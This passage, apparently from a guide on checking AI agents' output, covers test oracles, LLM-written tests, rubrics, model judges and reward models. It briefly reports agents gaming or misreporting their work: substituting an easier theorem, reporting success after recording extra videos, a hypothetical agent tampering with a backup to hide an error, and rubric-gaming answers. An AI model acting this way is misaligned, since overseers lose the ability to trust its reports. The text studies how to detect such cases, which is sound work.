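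A proof may also cover a weaker result than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Xena's count. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so.

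Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, though not always. Xena's extreme example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. The definitions behind its Lean statement take about 5,600 lines, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have checked them all. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem could be proved from them. This is decent evidence here because a mistake in a list that claims to be complete would probably make the theorem false.

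When an AI system writes the proof, it should not also control the statement being proved. For cases where someone might cheat, Lean's manual recommends that a person write the statement in an environment the prover can't alter. A tool called comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. This stops an agent from substituting an easier theorem, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the person's statement.

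Proving the manager's nightly script correct would be easier than proving any of these theorems, but the same caution applies. A script that deletes every customer satisfies the first version of her postcondition, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. Adding the second clause would rule out such a script, but it still wouldn't help with the old address whose typo a clerk had just fixed.

For a single merge, checking the postcondition on the finished database is enough. It gives her the same assurance as a proof about the only database that matters, and if she later changes her rule for duplicates, a programmer can adjust the check in a line or two. A proof starts to be worth the effort if other companies will run the script on databases she will never see.

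## Checking results when the right answer is unknown

The manager's checks on the merge depend on her rule that records with the same name and email address belong to one customer. If she drops the rule and asks the agent to find the duplicates using whatever evidence it can, nobody has a correct list to compare its result with, because producing that list is the agent's task.

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) describes programs that people write precisely because they don't know the answer. A tester can run such a program but can't look up whether its output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the test oracle problem. It defines a test oracle D as a function that returns true or false for an observed behaviour a. The function may be partial, giving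 no verdict on some behaviours. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), where G is an imaginary oracle that is always right, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). A sound oracle therefore makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round. Oracles can't in general be both sound and complete, so *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls an oracle a tool that helps a tester decide whether a program passed, but sometimes points to the wrong decision.

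### Changing the input and predicting the effect

Someone who doesn't know the right output may still know how it should change when the input changes. Few people can say what e^0.3 is, but e^0.3 × e^−0.3 must equal 1, and a program that gives anything else (apart from rounding) is wrong. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The bank's test, in which only the applicant's nationality changes, uses one too. The procedure is always the same:

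1. Run the program on some input and keep the output.
2. Change the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output.
3. Run the program again.
4. Fail it if the two outputs don't have the predicted relation.

The relation doesn't have to be arithmetical. Barr and colleagues describe tests of search engines based on logical rules. For example, a search for pages that meet one condition must not find more pages than a search for pages that meet either that condition or another.

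Two relations suit duplicate detection. One is the shuffling check from earlier, and the other is that adding an exact copy of a record must not add a customer. Take four records:

| Record | Name | Email address | Postal address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane Smith | jane@example.com | 12 Mill Street |
| 2 | Jane Smith | jane@example.com | 4 Station Road |
| 3 | Ann Lee | lee@example.com | 9 Hill Road |
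| 4 | Tom Lee | lee@example.com | 9 Hill Road |

The right result is three customers, because the manager has said that Jane moved and that the Lees are two people. Neither check uses that fact. A tester first reorders the records as 1, 3, 2, 4, and then goes back to the original order and puts a copy of record 1 directly below record 1:

| How the program decides | Original order | Reordered | With the copy | Checks |
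|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares names and email addresses | Merges 1 and 2 | Merges 1 and 2 | Still three customers | Passes both |
| Does the same, but only with the record directly above | Merges 1 and 2 | Merges nothing | Still three customers | Fails the first |
| Compares names and email addresses, but never merges more than two records | Merges 1 and 2 | Merges 1 and 2 | Four customers instead of three | Fails the second |
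| Compares only email addresses | Merges 1 and 2, and 3 and 4 | Merges the same pairs | Still two customers | Passes both |

The last program is wrong because it merges Ann and Tom into one person. Neither check can detect this, because the program merges them in every order and a copied record always has the same email address as the original. A program that merged the entire database into a single customer would also pass both checks.

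A third relation would catch the email-only program. If the tester changes Tom's name to one that nobody else has, his record must not merge with any other. But whoever writes this relation must already know that the name matters, which is part of the missing rule. The manager's earlier answer about the Lees also catches this program. One answer from her can catch an error that no number of shuffles would, because shuffling only tests whether the program's results are consistent with each other.

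A correct program can also fail a relation. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that a relation holds only under certain conditions, which its author may not have stated. For example, if Jane's two records have the same date, shuffling them may change which address survives, and the manager never said which one should. The checker should compare which records merged and leave the addresses to another check. An agent that gives different results on identical input needs a statistical comparison, as in the bank's case.

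### Comparing with another program

A tester can also ask two programmers to write the merge separately from the same instruction, run both programs on the database, and examine every record where the results differ. With several programs, the tester can accept an answer that at least a set number of them give. Barr and colleagues describe versions that require a majority and versions that require all the programs to agree.

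If the instruction allows only one answer and two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistake. If each program misjudged 5% of pairs of customer records and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of pairs (0.05 × 0.05). But if both programmers assume that a shared email address means one customer, both programs will merge the records of every family that shares one, and comparing the results won't reveal the mistake.

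The same applies to agents. Liang and colleagues note that agents that share a model or context can make the same errors, while a checker that consults an independent source adds new evidence even if it runs on the same model. A second agent that could read the delivery company's records would probably help the manager more than five that reread the customer table.

The other program can also be an earlier version of the same one. In a regression check, the tester saves the old version's outputs for a set of inputs, runs the new version on those inputs, and examines any differences. This works well when a programmer only wants to make the nightly script faster, because no output should change. But the check treats the old version's mistakes as correct. If last month's script merged the Lees, a repaired script will fail the check. When the requirement has changed, someone has to replace the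 affected outputs with new ones that the old version can't produce.

### Rules for every input, and crashes

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule, called a postcondition, that every output must satisfy, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to try it on, which can include cases that nobody thought of. In Liang and colleagues' sorting example, the output must be in order and contain exactly the items in the input, and the original list must stay unchanged. A test that checks only the order can run every line of the sorting code without revealing that the code has overwritten the original list.

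The invented inputs need as much care as the rule. If a generator makes up names and email addresses at random, few records will match, so the code that merges them will rarely run. The generator has to create duplicates deliberately, and it will create only the kinds its author thought of.

A crash check requires the least knowledge, because the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for. The tester runs the program on many inputs, including damaged ones, and fails it if it stops with an error or never finishes. The check misses every wrong answer that arrives without an error, including the merged Lees. It can also fail correct behaviour, since a script may be right to stop when it finds a record without a date.

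### Asking a model for the expected result

A language model might work out the right answer from the requirement, which would make these indirect methods unnecessary. Ma and Eisty (2026) tested this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, using ten real bugs from Lang, a Java library of small text and number utilities in Defects4J. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired code, described the corrected behaviour in non-technical language, deliberately keeping some ambiguity, and wrote a reference oracle by hand. Five models then wrote their own oracles in Java. The models received the requirement and the details needed to make the code compile, such as the method's name and input types, but no source code or examples.

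On the test cases for each bug, the models' oracles agreed with the reference from 66% (Mistral-7B) to 89% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. For four of the five models, the oracles agreed with the reference two to three percentage points more often than with the actual program, as one would expect, since the models had only the requirement to work from.

Ma and Eisty also had ChatGPT 5.1 rate how technical and how ambiguous each requirement was, from 1 to 5. Neither rating predicted accuracy. A requirement about time zones was rated 4 for ambiguity, and every model handled it perfectly. The clearest requirement, about white space, was rated 1, yet the models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on it, where 1 is perfect. Across the five models, the correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.36 to 0.03 for ambiguity and from −0.50 to 0.24 for technicality. With only ten bugs, a correlation has to exceed about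 0.63 in size to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Ma and Eisty call it a pilot, and suspect that models do well when the required behaviour resembles common code and badly on rules with several numerical steps. All five models failed on one such rule, which chooses a number format by counting digits.

The test was easier than the manager's situation in one respect, because the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the repair, so it described the behaviour that had gone wrong. She would be writing hers without knowing which detail will matter. An oracle that is right 89% of the time would also be tiring to use, since it would give about 440 wrong verdicts on 4,000 merged customers. The five models are well behind current ones, though, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

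### When the model can see the program

Ma and Eisty hid the program from their models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) say in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* that the usual practice is to show the model the code it has to test. A model that sees the code may describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models whether a test's stated result was correct. In a revised version of the paper, GPT-5-mini recognised 92% of correct results when it saw correct code, but only 65% when the code contained a planted fault. Warning GPT-4o-mini, an older model, that the code might be buggy didn't change this tendency. When the researchers replaced descriptive names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with `test0`, and did the same to the variables, GPT-4o-mini's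 accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, so it had evidently been getting some of the programmer's intent from the names.

Zhao and colleagues measured what happens when models write whole tests. They took 318 methods with real bugs from Defects4J and ran every test on both the faulty and the repaired version. The averages for 11 models, some of them run both with and without reasoning, were:

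| What the model saw | Tests that require the faulty behaviour | Tests that catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired code | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| The faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The faulty code and a model's description of what it should do | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Only that description | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The remaining tests gave the same verdict on both versions or didn't run. One bug was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when Java stores them as different types of object, but the faulty version returned "false" in that case. A model given the faulty version wrote a test that required "false".

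Hiding the code helped, while adding a description beside it made almost no difference. But the model had written the description from the faulty code, so the description contained some of the same bugs. Liang and colleagues warn that such a description still isn't independent of the program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model the original task description and no code. Better models won't necessarily stop tests from confirming faults. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the models that caught the most faults when shown repaired code also wrote the most tests that confirmed faults when shown faulty code.

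*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Two older models were given the faulty code for 36 real Java bugs. When the prompt included the whole class, 54% of the oracles they wrote failed the faulty version and passed the repaired one. But the models only had to fill in the expected result, which the researchers had removed from a developer's test, so the input already triggered the bug. The two results are compatible if models can often predict the correct result for a given input but rarely produce an input that exposes the bug.

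Tests that require faulty behaviour do more damage when a project keeps them. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and 2–5% revealed the fault. Ordinary tools keep only tests that the current code passes, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed a fault. In one case, the fault made a function stop with an error when called with its default settings, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

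Charoosaei and colleagues tracked the tests that confirmed a fault as the projects changed, and 83–91% still confirmed it at the end. Anyone who repairs such a fault will see a test fail and may think the repair is wrong. The rates were lower in the Zhao study, and they may differ for real bugs because the planted faults were small artificial edits. The manager can avoid much of this problem by having a model write the tests from her instruction and her answers about specific records before it sees any script.

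### Which instructions come within reach

With these methods, a program can partly check many instructions for which nobody has an answer key. They work best when the output is data that a program can compare:

| Instruction | A check that needs no answer key | A poor result that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Find every contract with a penalty clause | Searching two halves of the folder separately finds the same contracts as searching all of it | The agent misses every scanned contract |
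| Forecast next month's sales | Entering past sales in cents instead of euros multiplies the forecast by 100 | The agent repeats last month's figures, even for December |
| Plan the cheapest delivery round | Adding a stop never makes the round cheaper | The van visits the addresses in the order of the list |
| Translate the manual into Portuguese | Every part number in the original appears in the translation | A safety warning has the opposite meaning |

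If every correct result satisfies a rule, a result that breaks the rule must be wrong. Passing is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, because incorrect results can satisfy the rule too. In Barr and colleagues' terms, such a check is complete but not sound. Adding rules may exclude more wrong programs, but a consistent mistake like the email-only merge can still satisfy many of them. When the check compares a script with another program, passing isn't even necessary, because a correct script will fail if the other program is wrong.

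These methods still can't check whether the email is tactful. All of them except the crash check need a program that can tell whether two outputs agree or whether one output satisfies a rule, and nobody knows how to write an exact rule for tact.

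## Using rubrics, model judges and reward models where no program will do

The manager can still describe some of what she means by tact, and she would recognise a tactless email if she read one. To automate the check, developers can turn her description into a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and have a model judge assess whether an email meets each one. Or they can record which emails she prefers and train a reward model to predict her choices.

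### A rubric for the email

Suppose the agent drafts this:

> Hi all, thank you for your patience this week. We have merged 412 duplicate customer records, and each customer now has one record with the latest address. If a record looks wrong, please reply to this email. Most of the duplicates arose because people did not search before adding a customer, so please take more care in future.

The rubric below takes its weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assigns 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a likely mistake.

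| Criterion | Weight | Who or what checks it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of merged records is correct | 1.0 | A model finds the number, and a program compares it with the database | Met |
| The email doesn't blame the team for the duplicates | 1.0 | A model judge | Not met |
| It names no member of the sales team | 0.9 | A program with a list of names | Met |
| It has at most 80 words | 0.7 | A program | Met |
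| It tells the team what to do if a record looks wrong | 0.7 | A model judge | Met |
| It thanks the team | 0.3 | A model judge | Met |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all of them:

(1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 4.6 = 3.6 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.78

A program can fully check two of the six criteria and partly check a third one. The judge gets much narrower questions than "Is this tactful?"

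The total is less helpful, because a second draft that blames nobody but forgets the thanks and the advice about wrong records also scores 0.78. The manager could send that one after adding a sentence, whereas the first would annoy the whole team. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same fault in medical rubrics, where a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with minor advice. In one response, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Training on such totals raised rubric scores while the answers became less appropriate. Grouping the criteria so that they had to be met together, without rewording them, recovered a third of the loss. For acceptance, the manager can require every criterion with a weight of 0.9 or more and use the total only to choose among drafts that pass.

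Programs can probably check less of most rubrics than of this one. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model try to match 75 criteria from three existing evaluations to four simple programs, such as one that detects repeated phrases. The model found no match for any of the criteria. A larger choice of programs would have helped, but people tend to write rubrics for the qualities that programs can't measure.

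### From rubric to reward

A rubric score can also replace a verifier's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues did this with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions:

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge scores each answer against the rubric.

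They tried two ways of scoring. In the first, the judge decides each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights, as for the email. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark produced better models overall, but it doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

To find out where the benefit came from, they trained one small model in several ways on part of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. They tested each version on 1,000 other conversations from the set.

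| What the judge had during training, besides the question and answer | Test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points alone, and together they added twelve. The physicians' rubrics were no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged both the training and the test, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. But training on scientific rubrics also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, where a judge's biases matter little. The improvement was up to 7% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric. Weighting the rubric's criteria made little difference. In a similar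 experiment, removing the labels that ranked them from "essential" to "optional" raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to 130,000 everyday requests. A model first reads several answers of varying quality and lists the ways an answer could fail. Each becomes a yes/no question with a weight. A model judge scores every question from 0 to 100, and where a program can check the point exactly, its result is averaged with the judge's. On FollowBench, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. It reached only 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the judge.

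Checklists were the only method compared that improved the model on all five tests. A reward model called Skywork produced a better model on two tests of general conversation, with 44.8% against 36.2% on one of them, so the paper's title is slightly too strong. But Skywork also made the model worse at following detailed constraints. Checklists take a lot of computation. The judge scored each criterion 25 times to get a stable average, which took about four days on eight powerful chips. Five scores per criterion took 40 hours and gave less consistent gains.

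Later work tries to fix weaknesses in the questions and the judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, argue that a vague question can only yield a vague rubric, so their method first rewrites open-ended questions as specific scenarios. A model trained with this method scored 5.5 points higher on ArenaHard, a conversation test, than a model trained only to imitate examples. *MetaRubric* (2026) deals with "vacuous credit", where a judge marks a criterion as met although the required content is missing. For instance, a judge might credit an email with advice about wrong records that it never gives, because the email is so polite. *MetaRubric* adds explicit checks for the required information or action, and reports consistent improvements on medical tasks.

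### A judge that looks for evidence

A judge that reads only the email can't know whether the agent really merged 412 records. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that goes and looks. It starts once an agent has finished a task on a phone or computer:

1. It inspects the device to learn which applications, folders and databases exist.
2. It writes a rubric of what must now be true, and marks each requirement as mandatory or not.
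3. It chooses checks, such as taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and uses each finding to decide what to check next.
4. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. The run passes if evidence supports every mandatory requirement, and fails if evidence refutes one. Otherwise the judge abstains.

Under these rules, a verifier can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. In one test, the agent was asked to record a single video but recorded three and reported success. Two other verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA failed it after finding the extra clips in the phone's media store.

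Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged the final screenshot and with a checking program that a model had written for each task. The middle columns show how often each one accepted a failed run:

| Setting | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs that VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
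| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA has few false acceptances partly because it can abstain, which leaves up to 30% of the runs for someone else to review. When it did decide, it was right 89–95% of the time. About 18 of its 28 apparent false acceptances on the desktop were correct, because the benchmark's official checker had wrongly failed those runs.

Access to stored data made the biggest difference. VeriCUA decided 45% of the runs when it could see only the phone's screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no increase in false acceptances. The advantage shrinks when it has only a recording of the run. On 1,019 recordings labelled by people, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time using Gemini 3 Flash, while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time in a single call.

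*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different judge, which is trained to decide what to check and when to stop. For example, if every slide in a presentation needs notes, one slide without them proves failure, but GPT-5.4, without that training, asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. Across three benchmarks, the trained judge, a far smaller model, agreed with the official results 74.1% of the time, against 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its prompt.

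Either judge could count the merged records in the manager's database, but neither has an advantage on the question of blame, because all the evidence for that is in the email.

### Learning from comparisons

Suppose the manager prefers one draft to another but can't say why. A reward model can learn from the choice alone. The usual method rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and developers used it to train the first popular chat assistants. The model gives each email a score r, and the probability that a person prefers email A to email B is:

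P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and two points 88%.

Suppose an untrained model scores the draft that blames the team 1.5 and the blameless draft 0.5. These scores imply a 27% chance that she picks the blameless draft, which she does. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her actual choice, here −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If the two scores end up swapped, the probability rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can also score emails that nobody has compared.

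The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. This limits its use in acceptance checks, because the score can show which of two emails she would probably prefer, but no particular value means "good enough". The milder of two insulting emails still gets the higher score. Someone has to choose a threshold, perhaps by scoring emails that she has already approved or rejected.

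Comparisons also hide disagreement. If Priya always prefers email A and Mark always prefers email B, the best-fitting difference in score is zero, so the model rates the emails as equally good, even though neither person thinks they are.

Comparisons can capture a preference that nobody has put into words, such as a liking for a slightly warmer tone, but they also capture accidental patterns. If the blameless drafts happen to be shorter, the comparisons don't show whether the manager cares about blame or length. Gunjal and colleagues list length and formatting among the features that reward models wrongly rely on. A rubric mentions blame explicitly, and the manager can correct it in a minute if it is wrong, but it contains only what its writer thought of.

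A verifier's accuracy at predicting people's preferences is a poor guide to how well it will train a model. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, Skywork picked the preferred answer 89.9% of the time on a set of difficult chat examples, while checklist scores picked it 80.7% of the time, so what the checklists reward differs measurably from what people prefer. Training with the checklist scores still produced better instruction-following.

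### Whether judges agree with experts

No judge can agree with every expert when the experts disagree, so a judge's agreement with experts means little unless we also know how much the experts agree with each other. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured both on realistic work from 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's, taking over an hour per comparison, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 did the same. A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Averaged over all samples, it was 65.7% between the grader and experts and 70.8% between experts, compared with the 50% expected from two graders flipping coins.

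In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model judge. They analysed 60,896 verdicts to find out why physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in strictness between physicians hardly mattered, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Supplying missing facts should therefore help, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases and was not explained by anything they could measure.

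Other studies cover very different material. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked objective points in professional work, such as computed values and required fields. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of research reports, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had experts mark answers to business cases.

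| Source | What they judged | Measure | Judge and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Objective points in professional work | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Pairs of work products | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Medical answers | Agreement | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Pairs of research reports | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
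| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Answers to business cases | Marks within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |

The reliability of a verdict depends far more on the subject than on the judge. A judge that is as good as an expert is nearly always right about a computed value, but matching an expert on research ideas is a rather low standard.

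A judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, without knowing more than they do, by tracking their average opinion and avoiding individual quirks. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in German tax law gave identical marks to only 3 of 20 statements, yet a judge's marks closely followed their average. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges against verdicts that physicians had settled by review. The judges scored 0.795 to 0.851 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while individual physicians scored 0.756 against each other. This doesn't make the judges better physicians, because they were compared with verdicts from which review had already removed individual slips.

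### Biases, and whether more judges help

The best-known bias of model judges was a preference for whichever answer came first (or, for some models, second). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that this bias has almost disappeared from this year's models. All five models in the study still favoured longer answers, though, and emotional tone and appeals to authority also swayed them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds almost no preference for length in 21 judges, but notes that it used only one rubric and one way of measuring length. The preference for longer answers seems to depend heavily on how researchers test for it.

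Model judges may also apply "short" differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had judges and people rate how wordy models were. The judges' ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. A manager who dislikes padding but doesn't mind a long email when the length is needed may find such a judge too literal.

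Favouritism is harder to remove. The GDPval grader, which is built on an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts when it graded strong OpenAI models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family even when they follow a rubric. If the manager's agent and judge come from the same company, she should expect the judge's scores to be somewhat too high.

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote, but judges, like separately written programs, often make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of judges n and the average correlation ρ between their errors:

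effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Its 21 judges had a ρ of 0.36, so their votes were worth 21 ÷ 8.2 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

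Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the panel outperformed every one of its members. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, finds that changing the family, the prompt or the training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors. Two or three judges from different companies provide most of the benefit of a panel. After that, the manager would learn more from asking Priya than from adding another judge.

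Making the judges agree with each other isn't a remedy either. Han and Kim found the criteria on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other noticeably more, but they agreed with human experts no more than before. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement improved convincingly.

### Whether rubrics remove the judgement or move it

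Supporters believe rubrics can extend automatic checking to most work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that splitting quality into criteria makes it feasible to verify work that has no exact check. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifier is just a rubric with one criterion, so rubrics generalise a method that already works. Their training results support this view. So do the results from GDPval, where a judge agreed with experts on office tasks that no program could grade almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, with a gap of about five points.

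However, the generalisation is weaker when a judge has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. The formula contains a term for each criterion that equals 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A program can compute that term by comparing an answer with a known solution, but a judge that checks an email for blame only estimates it, and that estimate is the judgement that the rubric was supposed to make automatic.

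Critics add that people also choose the criteria. Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and found that a poorly chosen criterion can fail correct answers. In a case about chest pain, one criterion required the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses to the translated case met it, although most correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's number. After they changed the criterion to require 119, 48 of the 54 met it. Over a third of the problems they corrected were unrelated to Japan. One original rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing.

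A rubric also can't settle questions its writers left open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They all agreed where the marking rules were explicit. But when the rules didn't specify how to grade the reasoning, the examiners split between two sensible readings, and nearly all the models adopted the majority's. A law school that saw only the models' marks would conclude that there was only one sensible way to grade the reasoning.

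A rubric does move the judgement, as the critics say, but that can be very useful. Some of the judgement becomes questions of fact, such as whether the email gives the right number, which model judges answer about as well as people do. The rubric's writer makes the rest of the judgement once, in writing, where others can dispute it. Whether a rubric is worth writing depends mostly on volume. A company that sends ten thousand customer emails a day can justify spending a week on one. The manager has a single 58-word email, which she could read in less time than she would need to write the first criterion.

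## Testing the checker before relying on it

The manager will rely on a checker for her nightly merge, but whoever writes it can misread her instruction just as easily as whoever wrote the merge script. A programmer can find many such mistakes beforehand by giving the checker results whose correct verdict is already known:

1. Collect good results, different results that are equally valid, ordinary mistakes and deliberate cheats.
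2. Run the checker on all of them, several times if a model makes any of the decisions.
3. Trace every condition in the checker back to the instruction, an answer from the user or a documented rule. Remove any condition that has no such source, or ask the user about it.
4. Alter the checker, one condition at a time, and see whether any verdict changes.

Suppose the manager's checker passes a merge if four conditions hold:

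- **A.** Each customer in the backup has exactly one remaining record.
- **B.** Every remaining record has its customer's newest address.
- **C.** Every order still belongs to the customer who placed it.
- **D.** The backup hasn't changed since the agent made it.

The programmer sets up a small database with Jane Smith and the Lees, and prepares six results:

| Kind | Result | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
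| Known good | A person has merged the records by hand | Pass |
| Different but valid | The same merge, but Jane keeps her other customer number | Pass |
| Ordinary mistake | The agent has done nothing | Fail |
| Ordinary mistake | Jane's merged record has her old address | Fail |
| Ordinary mistake | Tom Lee's orders now belong to Ann Lee | Fail |
| Deliberate cheat | Jane's record has her old address, and the agent has swapped the dates in the backup to hide it | Fail |

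A programmer might have added, for tidiness, a condition that the merged record must keep the lower customer number. The second result would fail this condition, which would bring it to light. Trying to trace the condition back to the manager's instruction would also reveal that the manager never asked for it.

### Altering the checker on purpose

The last step, called mutation testing, is to delete a condition from the checker and see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the test cases would not reveal that the condition was missing or broken.

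The manager's checker gives the correct verdict on all six results. When the programmer deletes condition B, the result with Jane's old address passes, so the cases test that condition. Deleting C or D also changes a verdict, but deleting A doesn't. The untouched database fails A because Jane still has two records, but it also fails B because one of them has her old address. The programmer needs a seventh result that fails only A, such as one in which the agent updated the address on both of Jane's records without merging them.

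Programs can produce many of these cases. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) started from a correct solution and left out one step or slightly changed one value to make a near-miss that a checker should fail. They also added a harmless step, such as an extra query that changes nothing, to make a valid variant that it should pass. They then tested the official checkers of several benchmarks on such cases. In one benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a bank. Its checker gave the right result for every case on 89 of 146 tasks, but passed at least one near-miss on 33 others. On another 23, it gave full marks to an agent that had done nothing.

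A checker in a different benchmark compared only five totals from a data-processing task, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Running a checker twice on the same answers can also reveal problems. One model judge graded 500 tasks and changed its verdict on 72 of them the second time.

### How well models write checkers

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested whether models can write reliable verifiers. They took 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Some ask an agent to call the right tools, some to change data in an application, and some to repair code. For each task, a model received the same instruction and environment as an agent that has to do the task, and wrote a verifier. The model never saw the 4,993 cases on which the researchers then ran its verifiers:

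| Kind of case | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 222 | Pass |
| Different but valid solution | 1,344 | Pass |
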